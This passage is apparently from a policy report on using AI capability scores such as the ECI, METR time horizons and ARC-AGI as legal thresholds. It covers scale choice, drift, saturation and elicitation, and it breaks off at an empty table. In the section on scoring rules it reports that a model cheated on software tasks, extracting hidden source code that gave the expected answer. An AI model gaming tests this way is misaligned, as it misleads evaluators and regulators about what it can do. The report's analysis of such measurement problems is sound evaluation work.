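The threshold matters much more than the choice of mean. With any of the three means, eight of the 15 models qualify as general-purpose at 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities but say that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well, and they name GPT-4o, the best-known general-purpose model of its time, as one that qualifies there. But all three of GPT-4o's means in their table are below 4.0, so it would not qualify until 3.75, the next lower threshold they tried. They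 may have had a rounded score in mind.

A threshold of 4.0 also fits poorly with the rest of the Act. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. All 11 models in the study with a published size have at least a billion parameters, but only two reach 4.0. And if the human norm held, 4.0 would require a model to solve half the tasks that only one person in 10,000 can solve, which is far more than "competently" normally means. Burden and colleagues also mention a human-normed score of 50% as a possible threshold. If that means tasks that half of people solve, it corresponds to level 0.3, and even Babbage-002 would qualify, although Zhou and colleagues report that it often repeats the question instead of answering it.

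Averages also assume more about the scale than a ranking does. A model at level 4 in every domain beats the invented model above on the geometric mean, 4.00 to 3.98. If every level on the scale were 10 points higher, the invented model would be ahead, 14.2 to 14. The geometric and harmonic means therefore need a scale with a true zero. Burden and colleagues suggest instead setting a pass mark in each domain and requiring passes in, for example, three of the four. This uses only the order of the levels, so it is easier to defend, although the threshold would still not cover a model just below the mark in two domains.

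### Working time and described levels

Unlike the other scores, METR's time horizon has an everyday unit. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, many of them in software engineering, and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people an hour in minutes, and it may fail a ten-minute task that doesn't suit it.

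Time is on a ratio scale, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. A legislator can picture a task that takes a skilled programmer a working day much more easily than an ECI of 155. However, the unit only describes the length of the tasks, so a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. The horizon also depends on how skilled the people are and on which tasks METR includes, and METR has revised the tasks. If METR timed slower workers on the same tasks, every model would have a longer horizon.

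Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A task that bundles ten of them takes longer and is harder to complete, but the arithmetic is no more advanced. ADeLe separates length from difficulty by treating the time a competent person needs as one of its 18 demands. The ADeLe Team argues that a single dimension like time explains and predicts much less than the full profile. The team is promoting a rival method, but its prediction results give the argument some support. However, the simplicity of a time horizon would make it easy to write into a law.

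The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took a third approach in its AI capability indicators, published in June 2025. These describe levels of ability in words, and experts decide which level AI systems have reached, without a formula for converting test results into levels. The ADeLe Team considers this less robust than basing levels on test results, but accepts that it is simpler and can be useful to policymakers. The indicators could help a legislature explain what kind of ability it is worried about. They would make a weak threshold, because a company whose model was close to the boundary of a level could dispute the experts' judgement, and there would be no calculation to check.

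### A success rate of 10%, 50% or 80%

ADeLe and METR's main measure both use a 50% success rate, but choosing a different rate can change which model is ahead. Suppose a model called Rowan has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Another model, Willow, has a 50% horizon of 45 minutes, and its odds fall to a quarter with each doubling. Rowan is ahead at 50%, but Willow is ahead at 80%, with a horizon of 22.5 minutes to Rowan's 15.

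| Required success rate | Rowan | Willow |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 9 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes |

Willow is more reliable on short tasks, while Rowan is more likely to complete a long one. A law that applied to models with a horizon of at least 20 minutes at 80% success would cover only Willow, and a threshold of three hours at 10% would cover only Rowan.

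There is a good argument for reading off a model's level at a low success rate when the ability is dangerous, because an attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable model. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a 2025 post by the AI security company Irregular, uses 10% as an example. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. But a 10% success rate across different tasks could mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case trying again wouldn't help. Irregular therefore recommends running each test several times.

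Even a 50% success rate seems low for the EU's phrase "competently performing", since few people would call a worker competent who failed half their tasks. A rate of 80% is closer to the ordinary meaning. Much higher rates are impractical because some benchmark questions have wrong answer keys, so even a perfect model would appear to fail them.

The 50% point can be estimated more precisely than higher or lower points, for the same reason that mid-range benchmark scores are the most informative on the ECI. The same small error in the measured success rate shifts the estimated level about 1.6 times as far at 80% as at 50%, and 2.8 times as far at 10%. A regulator that chose 10% or 80% for good legal reasons would need more test results to be equally sure whether a model is above the threshold.

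## How a scale shifts when tests and models change

A law that covers every model scoring at least 155 keeps its wording for years while evaluators change the tests, data and formula behind the score. Drift is a change in what a given score means that is caused by these revisions rather than by the model. It can bring a model under the law, or remove it, even if the developer hasn't changed the model. Scales that compare AI models with each other are the most vulnerable to drift. Using fixed tasks doesn't prevent it, because the tasks can contain errors, leak into training data or become too easy.

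### Tests that become too easy

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The formula behind the ECI shows how much information disappears when they do. With Epoch AI's values for ARC-AGI (difficulty 145.4, slope 0.21), a model with an ECI of 167, a few points above Claude Fable 5, has an expected score of

1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × 21.6)) = 98.9%

A model at 177 should get 99.9%. The table compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, whose slope is only 0.08.

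| Gain in ECI | Rise in expected ARC-AGI score | Rise in expected WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 to 150 | 47 points | 20 points |
| 157 to 167 | 7 points | 13 points |
| 167 to 177 | 1 point | 8 points |

On a 400-question test, the last step on ARC-AGI would be about four more correct answers. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that step equals more than eight months of frontier progress.

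Saturation makes the scores of the best models depend on fewer tests, so a mistake in one of those tests has a larger effect, though saturation doesn't change any score by itself. More testing can offset this. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Contrary to Zhu's expectation, the strongest models had more certain scores than the weakest, because developers and leaderboards run more tests on frontier models. The median standard error was 0.084 in the top fifth of models and 0.187 in the bottom fifth.

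### Faulty and leaked questions

Wrong answer keys distort capability estimates much more near the top of the scale than in the middle. Suppose a test has ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, but 2% of its answer keys are wrong, so a model gets no credit for those questions even when it answers them correctly. A model that should score 50% would get 49%, and an estimate based on this test alone would be 0.2 ECI points too low. A model at 167 ECI would get 97.0% instead of 98.9%, and its estimate would be about 162. Correcting the keys would raise that estimate by about five points.

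Finding the faulty questions takes a lot of work, so researchers look for suspicious patterns in the answers. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by overall performance and had each answer every question 20 times. Stronger models should usually do better on a sound question, so the researchers flagged questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. They repeated this with two other groups of models.

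| Benchmark | Share of questions flagged |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 48% to 58% |
| MMLU | 27% to 32% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4% to 28% |
| MATH | 4% to 8% |

A flagged question needs checking and may not contain an error. The wide range for GSM8K shows how much the result can depend on the models. But some of the flagged questions that Hu and colleagues inspected did have mistakes in their content or scoring. The high rate for GPQA should matter to regulators because GPQA Diamond, a subset of these questions, has the largest weight in the formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU.

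Leaked questions cause the opposite error, because a model that saw a test's questions in training scores higher than its ability warrants. In a joint fit like the ECI's, the leak also makes the test look easier than it is, which lowers the scores of models that weren't trained on it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than others do, so their models may be further behind the frontier than their scores suggest.

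Zhu looked for leaks in ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Zhu tested whether models from different release years did better or worse on each benchmark than their overall capability predicted. Six of the nine benchmarks with enough data showed such differences. Leakage could explain them, but so could other differences between models from different years. A stricter check would compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but Zhu couldn't run it for seven of the ten because those benchmarks are older than nearly every model in the data.

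### New versions of a test

When Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026, the best score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. The company had replaced three tests, including MMLU-Pro, with new ones on factual knowledge, professional tasks and physics research. A law with a threshold of 60 would have covered the leading models before the update and none of them afterwards.

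In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is eight points below the best score on the version retired in January, although frontier models had improved considerably since then. A test proposed for legal use can also go out of use quickly. MMLU-Pro was the first screening test in the 2025 proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, and a leading index replaced it within a year.

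### New data and new methods

An index can drift even if its tests stay the same, because its scores are fitted jointly and new results for one model can change another's score. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes these shifts as slight, but some published scores have moved by two to four points. The table compares an earlier set of values with those Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Model | Earlier ECI | September 2026 ECI | 90% interval in September |
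|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 138.8 | 141.1 | 136.9 to 143.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 142.0 | 145.9 | 144.1 to 147.5 |

A law with a threshold of 145 would have exempted GPT-5 mini under its earlier score and covered it under its later one. The earlier score also falls outside the later score's interval. Such an interval measures a score's uncertainty for one set of data and one method, so it does not account for changes in either.

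Part of the rise may come from a change of method. The earlier values are for GPT-5 nano at the "high" reasoning setting and GPT-5 mini at "medium". Epoch later switched to using each model's best result across settings, as the news site Aigazine reported. This can raise a model's results but never lower them, and it doesn't change the results of a model tested at only one setting. The switch can also move the GPT-5 anchor, which would shift other scores.

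The treatment of uncertainty matters too. Zhu tried a correction that pulls uncertain scores towards the average of comparable models:

corrected score = average + λ × (score − average)
λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the model's score and τ² is the variance of true capability among those models, which Zhu estimated at 0.275. Suppose two models both score one unit above average. If the first has the median standard error of 0.135, λ is 0.94 and its corrected score is 0.94 above average. If the second has barely been tested and its standard error is 1, λ is 0.22 and its corrected score is 0.22 above average. The correction is statistically sensible, but a law that used it would give developers a reason to publish few results.

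### Judges that change

Many open-ended tasks have no answer key, so evaluators use an AI model to grade the answers. The grading model's developer can update it without announcing the change. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grading model raised grades by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The effect on a capability score depends on the benchmark's slope. Near the middle of the curve, a rise of 0.05 in the benchmark result adds

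0.05 / (0.08 × 0.25) = 2.5

A grading error that adds about one ECI point to an estimate based only on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope would add more on a benchmark with WeirdML's shallower slope. An index that combines many benchmarks would reduce the error's effect, unless the same judge graded several of them.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Linking means placing scores from two tests, or two versions of one test, on a common scale. An evaluator can do this by running the same models on both and fitting a line or curve to the pairs of results. The ECI links its benchmarks this way, using models tested on more than one of them.

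This method assumes that each model performs equally well on both occasions, which requires the same model version, scaffold and computing budget. It also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. If the new test contains more programming, models that are strong in programming will gain, and the conversion will depend on which models the evaluator included. The conversion is reliable only within the range of ability that the shared models cover. A threshold near the frontier is at the edge of that range, and later models will be outside it.

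The alternative is to keep some of the old tasks in the new version. The evaluator already knows how difficult they are, so a new model's results on them show where it belongs on the old scale. The evaluator can then use the model's results on the new tasks to place those tasks on the same scale. This method doesn't require rerunning old models, which is a considerable advantage because developers retire them quickly.

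However, shared tasks have to keep the same difficulty. An exam board can keep its shared questions secret from students, but an AI developer may train on a shared task. The task then becomes easier for that developer's models, and the evaluator may mistake the leak for progress. Correcting a faulty task causes a similar problem, because the corrected task may be harder or easier than the original.

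With either method, the simplest link is a straight line:

new score = α + β × old score

If β is 1, the evaluator can convert every score by adding the same amount. For time horizons, researchers usually apply the formula to logarithms, so adding a constant multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If β is not 1, gaps between models grow or shrink in the new version, and no single factor converts every horizon.

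### Costa's audit

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted such a line to seven models that METR had tested on both its original task suite and the later version, Time Horizon 1.1. The slope between the logarithms was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

If one model's horizon is four times another's on the old suite, the estimated gap on the new one is

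4^1.206 = 5.3

The ends of the interval give gaps of 4.1 and 6.9. To see how this affects a threshold, suppose the two suites agree for a model with a one-hour horizon.

| Old horizon | New horizon | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.75 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1.00 |
| 4 hours | 5.3 hours | 1.33 |
| 16 hours | 28 hours | 1.77 |

A legislature that had set a threshold of 16 hours on the old suite would need one of about 28 hours on the new suite. If it used the factor for four-hour models instead, it would get about 21 hours and cover models that were exempt before. The 28-hour figure is very uncertain, because the slopes at the two ends of the interval give thresholds of 17 and 47 hours.

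This evidence is thin because Costa's paper is a preprint by one author, the slope relies on seven data points, and the lower end of its interval is close to 1. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, although they are estimates too. The result works better as a warning against assuming a fixed factor than as a conversion formula.

Costa also calculated how many shared models a more sensitive test would need. With seven, the analysis has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, but it would usually miss smaller differences. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models for METR's suites and 23 for MMLU and MMLU-Pro. These figures assume the noise and the spread of abilities stay the same. An evaluator who chose very weak and very strong models could use fewer, but even a smaller set could be hard to assemble because many older models are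 no longer available.

Whether a new test simply shifts the scale can depend on how the evaluator expresses the scores. In a comparison of six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope is 0.976 for the logarithm of the odds, which suggests a simple shift, but 1.312 for plain percentages. Both can be true if, for example, the new test divides every model's odds of success by four. Models that scored 80%, 90% and 95% on the old test would then score 50%, 69% and 83% on the new one. Their log odds would all fall by the same amount, but the gap between the best and the worst would grow from 15 percentage points to 33. Six models are too few to settle which description is right, and MMLU-Pro changed both the questions and the number of answer options.

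Linking a compute threshold to a capability score would be harder still. Costa's sample has 62 models, but only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one released in 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight models has a METR horizon. The sample doesn't include every model, but it gives a regulator very little data for matching a time horizon to 10^25 FLOP. METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so there are few independent measurements that could reveal an error in METR's scale.

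### Ways to keep a scale steady

One remedy is to fix the difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks that connect old and new models. Zhu did this in two stages, to get a stable scale for estimating how fast the price of AI falls at constant capability. The first stage estimates the difficulties and slopes of the ten linking benchmarks. The second holds those values fixed while fitting the other 54 benchmarks, so a new test with few results cannot shift the scale.

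However, any error in the ten benchmarks spreads to every score. Developers themselves reported 40% of the results on these benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others. When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks and fitted the scale again, the models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the spacing between them changed enough to alter the main result. With the scores as they stood, the estimated fall in price went from 59% a year to 32%. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, it went from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. After such a revision, a law based on rank would probably still cover most of the same models, while one based on a margin in points could cover a very different group.

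Zhu also had to correct for drift in the paper's own data. An earlier version estimated that the price index fell by about 52% a year. The last month of prices came from a different source, and the index dropped that month even though the median price change was zero for the 203 models priced in both that month and the one before. After Zhu removed the last month, the estimated fall was 40% a year.

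Elo ratings have a similar problem, which a frozen group of opponents can solve. In a typical Elo system, every newcomer starts with the same rating and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. Suppose a new model joins two equally good models, and all three have 1,000 points. The new model is stronger and beats each of the others ten times as often as it loses, which corresponds to a gap of 400 points. The total stays at 3,000, so the ratings settle at about 1,267 for the new model and 867 for each of the older ones. The older models each lose about 133 points without getting any worse.

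*JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) avoids this by comparing each new translation model with the same 20 opponents. A judge compares their translations of 70 texts, which makes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7 per model. The benchmark calculates each newcomer's score separately, so other newcomers can't affect it. It also numbers the versions of the opponent group, because scores stay comparable after a small correction but not after a major replacement of the opponents.

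This removes one source of drift but leaves two others. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and the best opponent already scores 9.94. A model with twice that opponent's odds of winning would score only 9.97, so the scale will saturate as models improve. The scores also depend on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also one of the 20 opponents and ranks second. Lin and Lensenmayer promise comparable scores only as long as the judge and its instructions stay the same.

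Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, address saturation by extending the scale upwards. Nine reference models attempt each task 40 times, and their results determine its difficulty. If a new model is too strong for the existing tasks, a search program adds complications to simple requests until it finds tasks that the model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then attempt these tasks too, which places the new tasks on the old scale.

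The extension gets less reliable as the gap between the new model and the reference models grows. Suppose the new model's odds of success are 50 times those of the best reference model. On a task that the new model passes half the time, the reference model would pass about 2% of the time and would have a 45% chance of failing all 40 attempts. If it did, a regulator could tell that the task is hard but not how hard. A regulator would have to add stronger reference models regularly, before the gap grew too large, and keep the old ones running. So far, the method has separate scales for four behaviours, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and none for general capability.

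For judges, Li proposes keeping a set of answers that people have already graded and having the current judge regrade one of them at regular intervals. These answers never change, so a shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge. The method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trial runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 on a second dataset.

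Li compared this with the common practice of running a standard significance test on the judge after every new grade. That gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. A test with a 5% error rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tries, so frequent checking almost guarantees one eventually. Li's method limits the total risk of a false alarm however often the evaluator checks. But if the judge and the system under test change at about the same time, the method reports only the change in the judge. The evaluator would then have to regrade the system's answers with a stable judge to find out whether the system had changed too.

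## Whether one score captures what the law is aiming at

A scale can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is how well a measurement captures what its users claim it does. For a capability threshold, validity depends on whether capability is one thing that a single number can express, whether more capable models are also more dangerous, and whether a score describes the model or the way it was tested.

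### Is capability one thing?

A single score makes sense if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, and they generally do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

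Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with sparse results spread over a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose coding and mathematics skills are uncorrelated among models released at the same time, but both improve steadily over the years. If this shared improvement accounts for three quarters of the variation in each skill, their correlation across all the models is 0.75. Yet a new model's mathematics results would not help predict whether it codes better than its current competitors.

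Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tried to separate the two effects with factor analysis, which is similar to PCA but considers only the variation that benchmarks share. Zhu used results on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the drop precisely, and the 95% interval for it includes zero.

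Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of tools. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four measure something that a general score misses. In the structural test, Zhu looked for a second factor stronger than random data of the same size would produce. The second factor's strength (eigenvalue) was 0.91, below the random-data cut-off of 1.57. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one professional benchmark at a time and predicted its results from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden results, while three factors explained 81%.

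The structural test points to one dimension and the predictive test to more than one. They can disagree because a second factor has to be fairly strong to stand out in a sample of 96, whereas a small gain in prediction is easier to detect. The gain was small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate. A regulator should probably care more about the 23% of variation that the average left unexplained, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about three models in ten are at least half a standard deviation better or worse at professional tasks than their general score predicts.

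The second dimension that Burnham found in Epoch AI's data, "Claudiness", is similarly weak. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation, compared with 69% in the EU proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, and the second was barely distinguishable from noise. However, noise would be unlikely to produce a ranking in which the five models with the highest Claudiness are all Claude models and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI.

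Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success on very different tasks, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters a great deal for a law, because in the deep world a high score is a warning about abilities nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it reflects only what developers chose to work on, and the next developer may choose differently. Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data as stronger evidence.

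*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that the factor common to benchmarks is a model's tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not identical to it. If a developer trains a model hard for many benchmarks, the model's scores rise on all of them, and a joint fit like the ECI's would count the increase as general capability.

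A single scale fails more clearly when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both tests. An August 2026 extension of the ECI therefore uses four axes: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out results much better than a single axis does. But only 6% of the cells in its table contain a result, and repeated runs produced the same four axes only under extra assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently. Capability may well have several dimensions, but there is not yet enough data to measure each of them reliably.

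### Does a higher score mean more danger?

Lawmakers care about general capability because they expect it to bring dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in software or helping to make a biological weapon. They also expect those skills to lead to harm once enough people can use the model. If they exempt models below a threshold, they must also assume that those models are not particularly dangerous. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right.

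Some evidence suggests that dangerous skills rise with general ability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is stronger overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at exploiting software flaws. According to OpenAI figures relayed by the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench against Sol's 78.5%, and 42.4% on ExploitGym against Sol's 30.3%. But both models come from one developer, which may have worked on all skills at once. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is more informative because it compared models from several developers. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched a model two months newer than the one it matched overall, so the general score was a fair guide to the cybersecurity score but not a substitute for it.

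Even when a general score correlates strongly with a specific skill, a threshold on that score misses many of the models that are best at the skill. Suppose a general score has a correlation of about 0.88 with cybersecurity skill, as Zhu's average did with the professional benchmarks, and both are normally distributed. A law that covered the top tenth of models on the general score would include about two thirds of the top tenth in cybersecurity. If the correlation were 0.68, the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories, the law would include fewer than half.

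Models built for a single field are the hardest case because their ECI may be low, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The next table shows two invented models on an index that averages five fields equally, with a legal threshold of 150.

| Model | Score in each of four other fields | Cybersecurity score | Average | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 151 | 151 | 151 | yes |
| Beech | 130 | 170 | 138 | no |

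Beech is much better than Aspen at cybersecurity, but the law wouldn't cover it unless its cybersecurity score reached 230. Whether a model like Beech is likely to exist depends partly on which of Burnham's worlds we live in. In the deep world, whatever made Beech so good at cybersecurity would have helped it in the other fields too, whereas in the contingent world a developer could build such a model on purpose.

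Capability is also an uncertain guide to harm. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, concludes that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Vanschoren is not an opponent of capability scores, having co-written the EU proposal with Hobbhahn. The risk depends on factors that a general score does not measure, such as how readily a model complies with harmful requests, which tools it can use and how many people use it.

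Vanschoren therefore wants regulators to combine capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour directly. These would cover the four risks that providers must always assess under the draft of the EU's code of practice that the study used:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

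To save money, every model would first take a cheap test of general capability, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that scored above a minimum or showed warning signs would go on to the expensive safety tests. Beech could avoid the expensive tests because the first stage does not test cybersecurity. Vanschoren makes an exception for models designed for or used in sensitive fields, but then the regulator has to know what a model is for, and anyone can put an open-weight model to uses that its developer never declared.

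The study also leaves unclear how to combine the two kinds of result. If the stricter rules require both high capability and harmful behaviour, they would exempt a very capable model that refuses dangerous requests, even if somebody could later remove its safeguards. If either is enough, the rules could cover many ordinary chatbots. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a test of resistance to prompts that invite dangerous or illegal answers.

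Separate thresholds for each danger would deal with Beech and show its developer which danger to address. But the tests vary in quality. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. The study's only example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which measures something closer to general capability than to any tendency to escape control. Even in cybersecurity, results depend heavily on the benchmark. Astra has saturated ExploitBench but scores less than half on ExploitGym.

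More thresholds also create more chances of a wrong result. If four tests each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, and their errors were independent, about 19% of harmless models would exceed at least one threshold.

A general score has one advantage over all of these tests, because nobody can write a benchmark for a danger that nobody has thought of, and a much more capable model is more likely to pose such a danger. Vanschoren accepts that fixed safety benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and recommends red-teaming, in which experts look for ways to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming is expensive, so a general score could help a regulator decide which models the experts should examine.

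### Does the score belong to the model or to the test?

An index assigns its score to a model, but evaluators always test a model together with prompts, tools, software and a computing budget. Using these to get a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it can change a result greatly.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, and a model scores well if it works out the rules and wins in few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same games. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other set-up used features that OpenAI designed for its models, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, and condensed long conversations to fit the model's working memory.

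| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The set-up affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points more with OpenAI's features and reasoning turned off than at maximum effort without the features. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, adding those features at maximum effort would raise an ECI estimate based on this test alone by about 18 points. Frontier models need more than a year to gain that much at the recent pace.

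ARC Prize interprets the two results differently. The standard set-up is the same for every developer's models, so its results can be compared directly. The other result shows how well a model works with the features its developer built for it.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the standard set-up for making models look worse than they are. The software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the criticism. Identical conditions can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to work differently.

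For a law about danger, the higher result is usually more relevant, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the set-up that works best. For a law that compares models with a reference model, both must be tested in equivalent set-ups. Widely circulated reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's result came from the standard set-up, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is clearly the better model either way, but with a closer pair of models, comparing results from different set-ups could easily reverse the order.

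The scoring rule can also greatly affect a model's score. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested in the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends on how it scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
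|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

A law with a threshold of 50 hours would exempt Sol under METR's usual rule and cover it under the other two. Sol's rank also depends on the rule. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

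METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense as a measure of programming skill, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But getting around a test's restrictions is also a skill, possibly a dangerous one, and the rule lowers a model's score for using it. Discarding the attempts counts them as neither successes nor failures, but it left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

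METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark results shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This was probably sensible, but it means that expert judgement replaced the score for a model at the frontier, where a legal threshold would have to work.

A test can also fail to measure a model's capability. In the EU proposal, DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 against a threshold of 0.99 and ranked 31st out of 33 models. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, scored 1.83. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and in this test it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. It got 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

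Hobbhahn and colleagues described R1's elicitation as broken and presented the whole table as an illustration. They suspected that there were other cases, and the table supports this. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other three tests. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH level 5, compared with 47.6% for GPT-4o. Such errors also affect the PCA weights, and therefore every other model's score.

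Under a real law, a developer could deliberately get R1's result by setting a low token limit. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the embarrassment of a bad score to discourage this. They also propose that the regulator's result should take precedence if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the developer claims to have used. That would not help if the developer had declared the low limit, because the model would run out of tokens in the regulator's test too. Hobbhahn and colleagues' test conditions for question-and-answer benchmarks do not include a token limit.

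### What a test protocol has to fix

Published evaluations often omit test conditions that a regulator would need to know. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text could be analysed, only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. A regulator therefore can't assume that scores collected from the literature are comparable.

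Several small losses in performance can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine test conditions each reduce a model's performance by 5%, and the effects multiply independently, 63% of the original performance remains. If each condition reduces it by 10%, 39% remains. They acknowledge that real conditions interact, so these figures are only an illustration.

Their list of what a capability claim should state includes the model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompts and sampling settings (which control how randomly a model chooses its words). The cases of Astra, Sol and DeepSeek-R1 add several more items.

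| What the protocol has to fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|
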